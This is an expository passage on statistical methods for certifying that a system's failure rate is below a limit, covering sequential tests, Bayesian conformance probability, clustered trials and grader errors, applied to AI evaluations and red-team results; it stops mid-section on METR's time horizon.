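The usual tool for choosing a plan is the operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of passing against the true failure rate. For a plan that runs *n* trials and allows at most *c* failures, the probability of passing at each rate is the binomial probability of *c* or fewer failures.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* describes a plan that allows up to 3 failures in 52 trials. A product with a failure rate of 1 per cent almost always passes, one at 5 per cent passes 74 per cent of the time, and one at 10 per cent passes 22 per cent of the time. The plan would therefore be useless for certifying a 5 per cent limit, even though it may sound strict.

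To plan for both errors, the parties pick two points on the curve, a bad failure rate that should seldom pass and a good one that should usually pass. They then use a computer to search for the smallest *n* and *c* that satisfy both conditions, because the equations have no direct solution. STAT T&E COE's *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (2013), a guide for US military testers, gives an example with a good rate of 10 per cent, a bad rate of 20 per cent and a 10 per cent risk of either error, which requires 86 trials with at most 12 failures allowed.

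In the running example, the bad rate is the 5 per cent limit, and the risk of a false pass is at most 5 per cent. The number of tests needed then depends on how close to the limit a system can be and still have a 90 per cent chance of passing.

| True failure rate that should pass at least 90% of the time | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 153 |
| 2% | 311 |
| 3% | about 830 |
| 4% | about 3,700 |

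Halving the gap between the good rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, as with the gray region in site surveys. A developer can often reduce the number of trials more by making its system comfortably better than the limit than by finding a more efficient test.

### Stopping early

Starting with 59 trials and extending the test only if something fails raises the risk of a false pass, as the two-stage procedure does. If an assessor passes a system with no failures in 59 trials, but after one failure extends the test to 93 trials and passes the system if there are no more, a system at the limit has a 7.5 per cent chance of passing. If the assessor keeps extending the test up to 181 trials, the chance rises to nearly 12 per cent. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness, because their coverage holds only when the sample size does not depend on the results.

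Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the data. They go back to ballistics testing in the Second World War and the work of the statistician Abraham Wald. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues) finds that the US Department of Defense has underused them in recent years. ISO (2017) publishes ready-made sequential plans for inspecting batches of goods.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two specific failure rates after every trial. Suppose they are the 5 per cent limit and a good rate of 2 per cent. After *k* trials with *x* failures, the likelihood ratio is

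$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{0.02}{0.05}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{0.98}{0.95}\right)^{k-x}$$

This is how many times more probable the results are at 2 per cent than at 5 per cent. Each clean trial raises it by about 3 per cent, and each failure cuts it by 60 per cent. The test has two boundaries, which depend on the permitted risks. With a 5 per cent risk of a false pass and a 10 per cent risk of a false fail, the system passes when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18, and fails when it drops to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Between the boundaries, testing continues. (The boundaries are approximate, but the risk of a false pass cannot exceed 5.6 per cent.)

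A system with no failures passes after 93 trials, one with a single failure after 124, and one with two failures after 154. A system that fails three times in the first 19 trials is rejected. On average, the sequential test takes about 130 trials if the true failure rate is 1 per cent, 200 if it is 2 per cent and 140 if it is 5 per cent. The fixed plan with similar risks always takes 311. But a single sequential test can run longer than that, so a developer with a firm deadline or budget may still prefer the fixed plan.

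*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the method to AI agents, whose trials can be expensive. It checks whether an agent still completes 90 per cent of its tasks or has dropped to 80 per cent. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 109, while the sequential test takes about 52 on average if the agent is still at 90 per cent. The paper gives an average of 34 if the agent has dropped to 80 per cent, but this seems to be a mistake, because Wald's formula gives about 54 for the stated error rates.

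Sequential testing can't certify a threshold with fewer trials than the zero-failure rule requires. If a plan passed systems after 50 clean trials, a system at the 5 per cent limit would pass at least 7.7 per cent of the time, whatever the plan's other rules. ISO (2006) introduced an earlier sequential standard by noting that ordinary plans need prohibitively large samples when failures number only a few per million. A sequential plan can reject a bad product early, but certifying a limit of one in a million still takes about three million trials.

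### Confidence sequences

Wald's test needs a fixed stopping rule, but testers often want to stop for unplanned reasons, such as running out of money or a change in the release date. *Anytime-valid* methods keep their error guarantee whenever the tester stops. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes one way to build them, by treating the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis.

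The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each trial at odds that would be fair if the system were exactly at the limit. In the running example, the wealth could grow by a factor of 0.98/0.95 after every clean trial and shrink to 40 per cent of its value after every failure. If the true failure rate is 5 per cent or more, the wealth does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every trial and declare compliance as soon as it reaches 20, which takes 97 trials if none fails.

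The 59-trial plan is the riskiest version of this bet because the tester stakes everything on every trial. Each clean trial multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95, and a single failure wipes it out. After 59 clean trials, the wealth is 20.6 times its starting value. With smaller stakes, the wealth grows more slowly but survives some failures.

A confidence sequence extends this from one threshold to all of them. The tester runs a separate bet against every possible failure rate and, after each trial, keeps the rates whose bets have not yet won. These rates form a confidence interval after every trial, and with 95 per cent probability all of the intervals contain the true rate at once. Each one is wider than an ordinary interval from the same data. According to Ray and Thakkar, a confidence sequence needs a small multiple of the usual sample size. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language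 Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences to evaluate a model on part of a benchmark. Its method uses older models' results to predict which questions will be most informative, selects those more often, and can stop at any point with a valid interval.

### Can a test show that a dangerous capability is absent?

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply these tools to AI safety in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that current evaluations are good at showing that a model can do something dangerous but seldom provide rigorous evidence that it can't. They treat absence as a threshold claim, with the null hypothesis that the model's success rate on the dangerous task is at or above a stated safety threshold.

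Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves, along with a sequential probability ratio test that needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They applied the tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were too small to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Those evaluations could easily have missed the capabilities, though this doesn't show that the models had them.

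Testing many capabilities at once can require a correction. Suppose a developer tests ten capabilities, each against a 1 per cent limit and with a 5 per cent permitted error. If all ten are exactly at the limit and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass can be as high as 40 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each capability would need 528 clean trials instead of 299. The developer needs this correction if it publishes ten separate findings and wants all of them to be right, but not if it makes only the single claim that all ten capabilities are below the limit. It would make that claim only if all ten passed, so the claim could be wrong only if a capability at or above the limit passed its own test by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent.

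### What a clean red-team result is worth

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to provoke harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures what a clean result is worth by comparing two hypotheses. One is that the model gives harmful answers at an elevated rate *p*, and the other is that it does so at a lower, acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half of *p*. If none of *n* prompts produces a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

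$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}$$

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. Kaur's main example is a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench. If the elevated rate is 0.1 per cent and the acceptable rate is 0.05 per cent, a clean result has a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the elevated rate a probability of 44 per cent afterwards.

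At higher rates the same benchmark is much more informative. If the true rate is either 1 or 0.5 per cent, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. Even a single harmful answer in 520 would shift them that way by a factor of nearly 7, because a model with the higher rate would give about five on average. It would therefore be a mistake to treat any harmful answer as proof of a dangerous model, just as the 59-trial plan fails many compliant systems.

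Kaur then asks when testing becomes hopeless. Suppose that no one can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, and that a clean result should at least double the odds in favour of the acceptable rate. Testing cannot achieve this if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not say that any particular harm is this rare, but argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for any that are. The boundary depends on the assumed budget, and a developer that could run 10 million independent prompts would lower it a hundredfold. Doubling the odds is also a modest demand, and shifting them a hundredfold with 100,000 prompts would require an elevated rate of at least about 9 in 100,000.

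A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one rate over another, so it depends on which two rates are compared. A confidence bound does not depend on that choice, and 520 clean prompts always give a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of 0.57 per cent. Some of the weakness in Kaur's example comes from how close its two rates are. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 2,995 clean prompts. That same result favours a rate of zero over 0.1 per cent by a factor of 20, but it favours 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent by a factor of only 4.5. The bound is the more direct measure for a finding that the rate is below a limit, while the ratio is more useful for deciding how much a clean result should change someone's mind.

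Kaur also audited eight evaluation suites, using only their sizes and assumed harm rates. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts that the zero-failure rule requires. At 0.1 per cent, none is large enough, since the biggest has 2,100 prompts. Comparing two models is harder still. If one model's harm rate is 1 per cent and the other's is 0.5 per cent, the suites have a 15 to 59 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and an 80 per cent chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

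The audit doesn't assess the quality of the prompts, and the suites don't all measure the same thing. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. The calculations also assume that prompts are independent, so suites full of paraphrases would do worse than calculated.

### Getting more from each trial

A test can need fewer trials if each one is more likely to reveal a problem. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign in which an expert adapts each prompt to the model's previous answers. Suppose such a campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. If the campaign would also succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure would be little evidence of safety.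 These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get because a developer would have to run the campaign against models already known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports doing so. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert writes.

*Importance sampling* concentrates the test on conditions where failures are likely, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose that dangerous conditions make up 1 per cent of a system's use, and that it fails in 10 per cent of them and nowhere else. Its overall failure rate is 0.1 per cent, so 1,000 ordinary trials would produce about one failure. If the tester instead draws half the trials from the dangerous conditions and half from ordinary use, there will be about 50 failures. The tester then weights each trial by the probability of its conditions in ordinary use divided by their probability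 in the test. Each failure here has a weight of about 1/50, so the 50 failures count as about one in 1,000 trials, which gives the correct estimate of 0.1 per cent.

The tester first has to find the dangerous conditions. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a statistical model that learns from each simulated test where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies. They also always draw some trials from ordinary use, which limits how large any weight can become. The upper bound therefore stays valid, though less precise, even if the search misses some dangerous conditions.

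In their simulation of adaptive cruise control, the bound approached the true failure rate much faster than with ordinary sampling. The benefit was more modest for a small drone, where the learned region missed some of the failures. A million simulated flights gave an upper bound of 1.38 per cent instead of 1.43 per cent.

The method is a poor substitute for the zero-failure rule in a small test. The exact binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted results, and the bound Dietrich and colleagues use instead is much looser when there are few trials. If half of *n* trials come from the dangerous conditions and nothing fails, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 17/*n*, compared with 3/*n* for ordinary trials. DNV, an assurance company that took part in the research, adds in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that any such bound also depends on a realistic simulator and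 the right assumptions about ordinary use.

Mathematical proof can reduce the number of tests far more. If a tester can prove that a program never fails on most of its inputs, only the rest need sampling. Ray and Thakkar show that if the unproven inputs account for one use in a thousand, a failure limit of one in a billion requires three million clean runs instead of three billion. If they account for one use in a million, 3,000 runs are enough. The tester has to sample directly from the unproven inputs, since ordinary use would hardly ever produce one.

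The tool DiSE divides a program's inputs into regions, tries to prove that the program behaves the same way throughout each one, and samples where the proof fails. In one experiment, it needed about 520 runs to decide whether a failure rate met a limit, while plain sampling could not decide the closest cases in 200,000 runs. On 59 of 126 programs from a public benchmark, DiSE found the exact rate with no remaining uncertainty.

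DiSE handles only deterministic programs with whole-number inputs, and the tester must know how often each input occurs in use, so DiSE could not certify a language model directly. But if ordinary code around a model provably blocks a dangerous action in all but one request in a thousand, the tester can apply the same arithmetic and concentrate testing on the requests that get through.

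## Does 95 per cent confidence mean a 95 per cent chance of compliance?

No, a 95 per cent confidence level only limits how often non-compliant systems pass. The chance that a certified system complies also depends on how many of the systems tested are non-compliant.

Suppose 1,000 developers apply under the plan that certifies a system against a 5 per cent limit after 59 trials without a failure. Suppose also that every compliant system fails 1 per cent of trials and every non-compliant one fails just over 5 per cent. A compliant system then has a 55 per cent chance of passing, and a non-compliant one 4.8 per cent.

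| Non-compliant applicants | Compliant systems that pass | Non-compliant systems that pass | Share of certificates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 497 | 5 | 1% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 276 | 24 | 8% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 55 | 44 | 44% |

The test and its confidence level are the same in every row. A clean run is 11.4 times as likely from a compliant system as from a non-compliant one, so by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds of compliance by 11.4. The odds rise from 9:1 to about 103:1 in the first row, but only from 1:9 to about 1.3:1 in the last. In this example, a certified system has a 95 per cent chance of being compliant only if about five in eight applicants comply.

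The share of wrong certificates also depends on how often the non-compliant systems fail. If they failed 10 per cent of the time instead of 5, only about 2 of the 900 in the last row would pass, and about 3 per cent of certificates would be wrong. A regulator that expects many applicants just over the limit could require 90 clean trials, which gives 99 per cent confidence. That would cut the share of wrong certificates in the last row from 44 to 18 per cent, but only 40 per cent of the compliant systems would pass.

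The usual mistake is to swap two conditional probabilities. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) notes that frequentists and Bayesians mean different things by "false positive". Frequentists, who define probability as a long-run frequency, calculate the probability of a false positive among products that don't work, while Bayesians, who also assign probabilities to hypotheses, calculate it among products that passed. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, makes the same point about intervals. Only a Bayesian credible interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value, and that chance depends on what the analyst assumed beforehand.

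### Conformance probability

JCGM 106:2012, a guide on measurement uncertainty, shows how to calculate the conformance probability, which is the probability that the true value meets the threshold, given the measurement and prior knowledge. Buyers usually want this probability. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes what is known about the item before the measurement, often from similar items. Bayes' theorem combines this prior with the measurement to give a posterior distribution. The conformance probability is the part of the posterior that lies on the permitted side of the threshold.

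If the posterior is normal with mean *y* and standard deviation *u*, and the threshold *T* is a maximum, then

$$p_c=\Phi\left(\frac{T-y}{u}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most *z*. For a minimum, the numerator is *y* − *T*.

The guide applies this formula to the Zener diode that fails under a guard band set for a 0.5 per cent risk. The diode's reading is 1.4 standard uncertainties below the maximum, so the formula gives it a 92 per cent chance of conforming.

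This calculation assumes that the assessor knew almost nothing about the diode beforehand. The conformance probability then equals the confidence level at which the one-sided bound just reaches the threshold, which helps to explain why people confuse the two. Counts of failures give a similar result. Someone who started by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would put the probability of compliance at 95.4 per cent after 59 clean trials. That prior gives a system only a 5 per cent chance of complying, but most of the non-compliant systems it allows for fail so often that a clean run practically rules them out.

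With more prior knowledge, the two figures can differ widely. *Role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (Puydarrieux, Pou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the prior has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 9, and an item measures 57 with a standard uncertainty of 5. Weighting the prior mean and the measured value by the inverse of their squared uncertainties gives a posterior mean of 55.3 and a standard deviation of 4.4. If the maximum were 60, the probability of conformance would be 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent from the measurement alone.

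### Specific and global risk

JCGM 106 separates the risk for one item from the average risk across production. The specific consumer's risk is the probability that a particular accepted item does not conform, given its measurement, so it equals 1 − *p<sub>c</sub>*. The global consumer's risk is the probability that an item picked at random from production is both non-conforming and accepted.

In one of the guide's examples, a factory makes resistors that must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms. Their true resistances have a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 10 in 100 do not conform. The factory measures each one with a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms and accepts readings within 0.18 ohms of 1,500. Out of 100 resistors, it accepts 84 and rejects 16. About one of the accepted resistors does not conform, and about seven of the rejected ones do.

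These figures give four different answers to the question of how likely a false pass is:

| Probability | Value |
|---|---|
| A non-conforming resistor is accepted | 10% |
| A resistor picked from production is non-conforming and is accepted (global risk) | 1% |
| An accepted resistor is non-conforming | 1.2% |
| A resistor that reads exactly 1,500.18 ohms is non-conforming (specific risk) | 16% |

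The guide's glossary defines global consumer's risk as the probability that "a non-conforming item will be accepted", which sounds like the first row, but its formula gives the second. In this example, the two differ by a factor of ten.

Global risk depends heavily on the production process. As Puydarrieux and colleagues note, if no item is non-conforming, the consumer's risk is zero however poor the instrument is. But global risk is an average, so it can be low even when the risk to the buyer of a borderline item, such as the resistor that reads 1,500.18, is high. Zumbrun, Jester and Cenker (2025) recommend in *From Confusion to Clarity* that calibration laboratories control specific risk where one false pass could be disastrous, as in aerospace, and global risk for routine, high-volume work.

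Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, extend the approach from single measurements to sampling. They estimate the share of defective units in a process or lot, which is uncertain because only some units are tested. They describe prior knowledge of this share with a beta distribution, whose parameters *a* and *b* act roughly like earlier counts of defective and good units. If a sample of *n* units contains *y* defective ones, the posterior for a process is a beta distribution with parameters *a* + *y* and *b* + *n* − *y*.

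By comparison, ISO's statistical vocabulary defines consumer's risk as the chance of accepting a lot with a given share of defective units. That definition is useful for designing a sampling plan, because the parties can agree on a defect rate at which lots should seldom be accepted. An inspector who already has a result still doesn't know the true defect rate, so consumer's risk is of little use to them, and the conformance probability helps more.

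The two can give very different impressions of the same plan. For a lot of 1,200 units and a quality limit of 1 per cent, a standard ISO plan tests 80 units and accepts the lot if at most 2 are defective. If exactly 2 are defective, and every defect rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the accepted lot exceeds the limit is about 95 per cent. Even with the most favourable prior that Göb and colleagues consider, in which the average defect rate is 0.3 per cent, the chance is about 62 per cent. The plan favours producers, since it accepts a lot even when 2 of the 80 units tested, or 2.5 per cent, are defective. Göb and colleagues suggest adding conformance probabilities to ISO's sampling standards, which would make such risks visible.

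### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. One chosen for convenience may include assumptions that nobody holds, and those assumptions can determine the result when a test produces few or no failures. Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this, first for systems such as nuclear protection software and later for automated vehicles.

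*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) requires only a limited prior belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is no higher than its design goal. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest probability of compliance.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the system meets its goal ε, and let *p* be the limit, which is higher than the goal. If the test produces no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε and the rest just above *p*. After *n* clean trials, the probability of compliance is at least

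$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Any other prior consistent with the belief gives a higher figure, because systems better than the goal would pass more often and systems well above the limit would pass less often.

With a goal of 1 per cent, a limit of 5 per cent and 59 clean trials, the formula gives 99 per cent if the prior confidence is 90 per cent and 56 per cent if it is 10 per cent. These figures match the first and last rows of the table of 1,000 developers, so that example is the worst case for someone who knows only what share of applicants have a failure rate of 1 per cent or less.

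Zhao and colleagues apply the Bayesian method to the claim that an automated vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, whose rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence. Someone who starts out 90 per cent confident that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles to reach a 95 per cent probability that the claim is true, while someone who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. The Bayesian and classical requirements are about equal when the prior confidence is 50 per cent.

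The advantage of a favourable prior can disappear after one failure. Suppose the limit is 4.12 deaths per billion miles and one death occurs. Even with 90 per cent prior confidence, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a prior in which all rates are equally likely. The worst prior is now one in which a vehicle that meets its goal is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that this vehicle does not meet it.

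The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the design goal, however much testing is done, if the only prior belief is about that goal. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one question, such as whether the rate is below a limit, may be too optimistic for another, such as the expected failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2026) find a similar problem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If a log counts a safety monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

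### Whose prior should count?

The developer usually knows its system best, but it also gains the most from overstating how good the system is. Suppose a regulator certifies any system whose probability of compliance, by the conservative formula, is at least 95 per cent, and lets the applicant choose the prior confidence that its system fails at most 1 per cent of the time.

| Prior confidence | Clean trials needed | Chance that a system at the 5% limit passes | Chance that a system with a 1% failure rate passes |
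|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19 | 38% | 83% |
| 50% | 72 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 10% | 125 | 0.2% | 28% |

A developer that claims 90 per cent confidence needs only 19 clean trials. If 90 per cent of applicants comply, about 5 per cent of certificates will be wrong, as intended, but if only 10 per cent comply, about 80 per cent of certificates will be wrong.

Frequentists reply that a regulator should not let an applicant's optimism lower the standard of evidence. The 59-trial plan limits the chance of a false pass to 5 per cent whatever anyone believes about the system. Ji counters that frequentist designs also depend on prior assumptions, such as the likely effect of a drug when researchers choose a sample size. They do, but under a presumption of non-compliance, planning too small a trial only makes good products more likely to fail, whereas a mistaken prior can make a bad product more likely to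 pass.

Under the FDA's draft guidance, the applicant proposes the prior but must justify it, fix it in the trial protocol, and allow time to agree on it with the agency. If the prior uses earlier trials, it can help to settle the method before anyone involved knows their results. The FDA also suggests sceptical priors where similar drugs have repeatedly failed. The agency has already accepted priors based on earlier data. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent recurrent gut infections, after a main trial that formally incorporated results from an earlier one.

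Another safeguard is to calibrate the Bayesian rule so that its false-pass rate stays below a fixed level. In the running example, a 5 per cent cap would again require 59 clean trials, whatever the prior. A developer with 90 per cent prior confidence would have to reach a 99 per cent probability of compliance instead of 95. The FDA considers calibration suitable for some designs, but does not always require it when a trial borrows outside evidence. The statistician Frank Harrell, whose objections Ji reports, argues that tying Bayesian decisions to frequentist error rates causes confusion, because decision-makers need to know the probability that the drug works given the data.

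Harrell is right about what a decision-maker wants to know, but the frequentist objection is stronger when the only source of the prior is an interested party. The best alternative source is a record of how earlier applicants' products turned out. Göb and colleagues recommend estimating priors from past samples where reliable data exist, and from structured expert interviews otherwise. A new kind of product may have no such record, and an old record can be misleading if a more lenient rule attracts worse applicants. In either case, a regulator can keep the 59-trial requirement and publish the likelihood ratio of 11.4 with its assumptions, so that buyers can apply it to their own estimate of how many applicants comply.

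## When is a correctly calculated interval too narrow, or about the wrong thing?

An interval is too narrow when the calculation overstates how much information the trials provide, or ignores a source of error such as an unreliable grader. It is about the wrong thing when the system behaves differently in the test and in use, and more testing then only gives a more precise estimate of how the system behaves in the test.

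### Trials that come in families

The exact interval assumes independent trials, but test items often come in families, such as ten paraphrases of one harmful request. A model that fails on one paraphrase is more likely to fail on the others, so another trial from the same family adds less information than a trial from a new family.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. If each family has *m* items and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, then

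$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The effective sample size, *n*<sub>eff</sub>, is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision. It equals the total number of trials when ρ is 0 and the number of families when ρ is 1.

Suppose a system was certified after 12 failures in 400 trials, but the trials were 40 requests, each paraphrased 10 ways, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes for the same request. The design effect is 1.9, so the test provides about as much information as 210 independent trials. A failure rate of 3 per cent in 210 trials gives an upper bound of about 5.7 per cent instead of 4.8, and the system no longer passes.

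Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this advice to language models. Miller's formula also works for families of different sizes:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}D_c^{2}},\qquad D_c=\sum_{i\text{ in }c}(s_i-\bar s)$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score on question *i*, *s̄* is the average score, and *D<sub>c</sub>* is the sum of the differences from that average in family *c*. When a model tends to get the questions in a family right or wrong together, these differences add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. In MGSM, a benchmark of 250 school maths problems in ten languages each, allowing for families raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

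Repeated runs of one item also form a family. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots mention individuals by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran 225 items 30 times each at a setting that makes a model give almost the same answer every time.

| Test | Answers | Families | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
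| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (maths) | 2,500 | 250 | 3.5 | about 700 |
| Naming of individuals | 2,400 | 120 | 5.9 | 407 |
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 9.3 | about 1,000 |
| Cultural values | 6,750 | 225 | about 30 | about 225 |

The loss can be larger still. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, generates about 45 questions from each rule, and results within a rule have a correlation of about 0.9. Adjusting for this correlation widens the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

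Repeating questions still helps a little. In an example from Miller where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Testers should therefore average the answers to each question and calculate the standard error from those averages.

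A test without failures gives no information about the correlation, because the results do not vary. A cautious tester therefore counts families instead of trials. If 59 independent families produce no failures, taking one trial from each gives the 59 clean trials that a 5 per cent limit requires. Fifty-nine clean runs of a single request support the limit only for that request.

### Which questions does the interval cover?

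*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's current guidance, separates two quantities that a single score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions that could have been in the set. Enough repeated runs can shrink the interval for benchmark accuracy almost to nothing, but the interval for generalized accuracy stays wider because a different set of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

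A threshold for real-world use is nearly always about generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues estimate it with mixed models, which give each AI model an ability and treat difficulty as varying randomly across questions. On three benchmarks and 22 AI models, this gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. The method needs more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

Mixed models also show what kind of extra testing would help. The AI models averaged about 83 per cent on both a table-reading task and a logic task. On the table-reading task, the results varied more from question to question, so a tester would gain most from new questions. On the logic task, the models were less consistent when repeating a question, so repeated runs would be more useful.

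### Errors by the grader

When failures are rare, even a good grader can badly distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose a system fails in 1 per cent of cases, and the grader catches every failure but also wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good answers. Among 10,000 answers, it rejects the 100 real failures and 198 of the 9,900 good answers. The measured failure rate is then 2.98 per cent, almost three times the true rate.

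If the grader instead misses 2 per cent of the real failures, it reports 98 failures, or 0.98 per cent, which is nearly right. Either mistake could be called a 2 per cent false-negative rate, depending on whether "positive" means a good answer or a failure, so a report needs to define the term.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let *r* be the reported failure rate, *a* the share of good answers that the grader rejects and *b* the share of failures that it misses. The corrected rate is

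$$\frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

In the first example, this is (0.0298 − 0.02) / 0.98, or 1 per cent.

The tester has to estimate *a* and *b* from answers that people have also graded, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the grader rejects 10 of 500 answers that people have confirmed are good. The 95 per cent interval for *a* then runs from 1.0 to 3.6 per cent. Even if the reported 2.98 per cent came from an unlimited number of test answers, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 2 per cent. The test could not show whether the rate is below 1 per cent, yet an interval that ignored the uncertainty in *a* and *b* would have zero width. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate an interval that includes both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the limited number of test answers.

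The correction fails when the reported rate is below the grader's false-alarm rate, because the corrected rate is then negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), whose grader had a false-alarm rate of 3.2 per cent, sets negative rates to zero, but such a zero is not evidence that nothing failed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the correction is also unstable when the grader is weak. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for the grader's errors in a certification test by moving the pass mark. This keeps the risk of a false pass at the chosen level, but a poor grader makes it harder for good systems to pass.

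When failures are rare, it is often simpler for people to check every answer the grader rejects. In the example, they would read 298 of the 10,000 answers and find the 100 real failures. They should also check a sample of the accepted answers, because missed failures can lead to a false pass. If the grader misses a fifth of failures, a system that fails 6 per cent of the time will have a measured failure rate of 4.8 per cent.

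Asking an AI grader to rate the same answer again is a poor substitute for checking its ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an answer by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

The questions and reference answers may be wrong too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed answers that had been marked wrong. On three benchmarks from public sources, the model was at fault in 4 of 152 cases. One grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is equal.

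On the physics questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent after physicists corrected the benchmark. A 95 per cent interval around the original score would have reached only about 54 per cent. Some of the rise may come from the change in questions, since the physicists kept only 116 of the 202. On this benchmark they also reviewed only questions where the grader had marked every attempt wrong, so they were unlikely to find wrong answers that it had accepted.

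As systems improve, flawed questions account for a larger share of their apparent failures. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the five most accurate image classifiers made 42 to 48 per cent of their errors on images with suspect labels. When the threshold is near zero, an assessor should therefore check each failure before counting it.

### The choice of statistical model

Some estimates depend on a statistical model, and their intervals are usually calculated as if that model were correct. One example is the time horizon published by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the AI's success rate on tasks of different lengths, then finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

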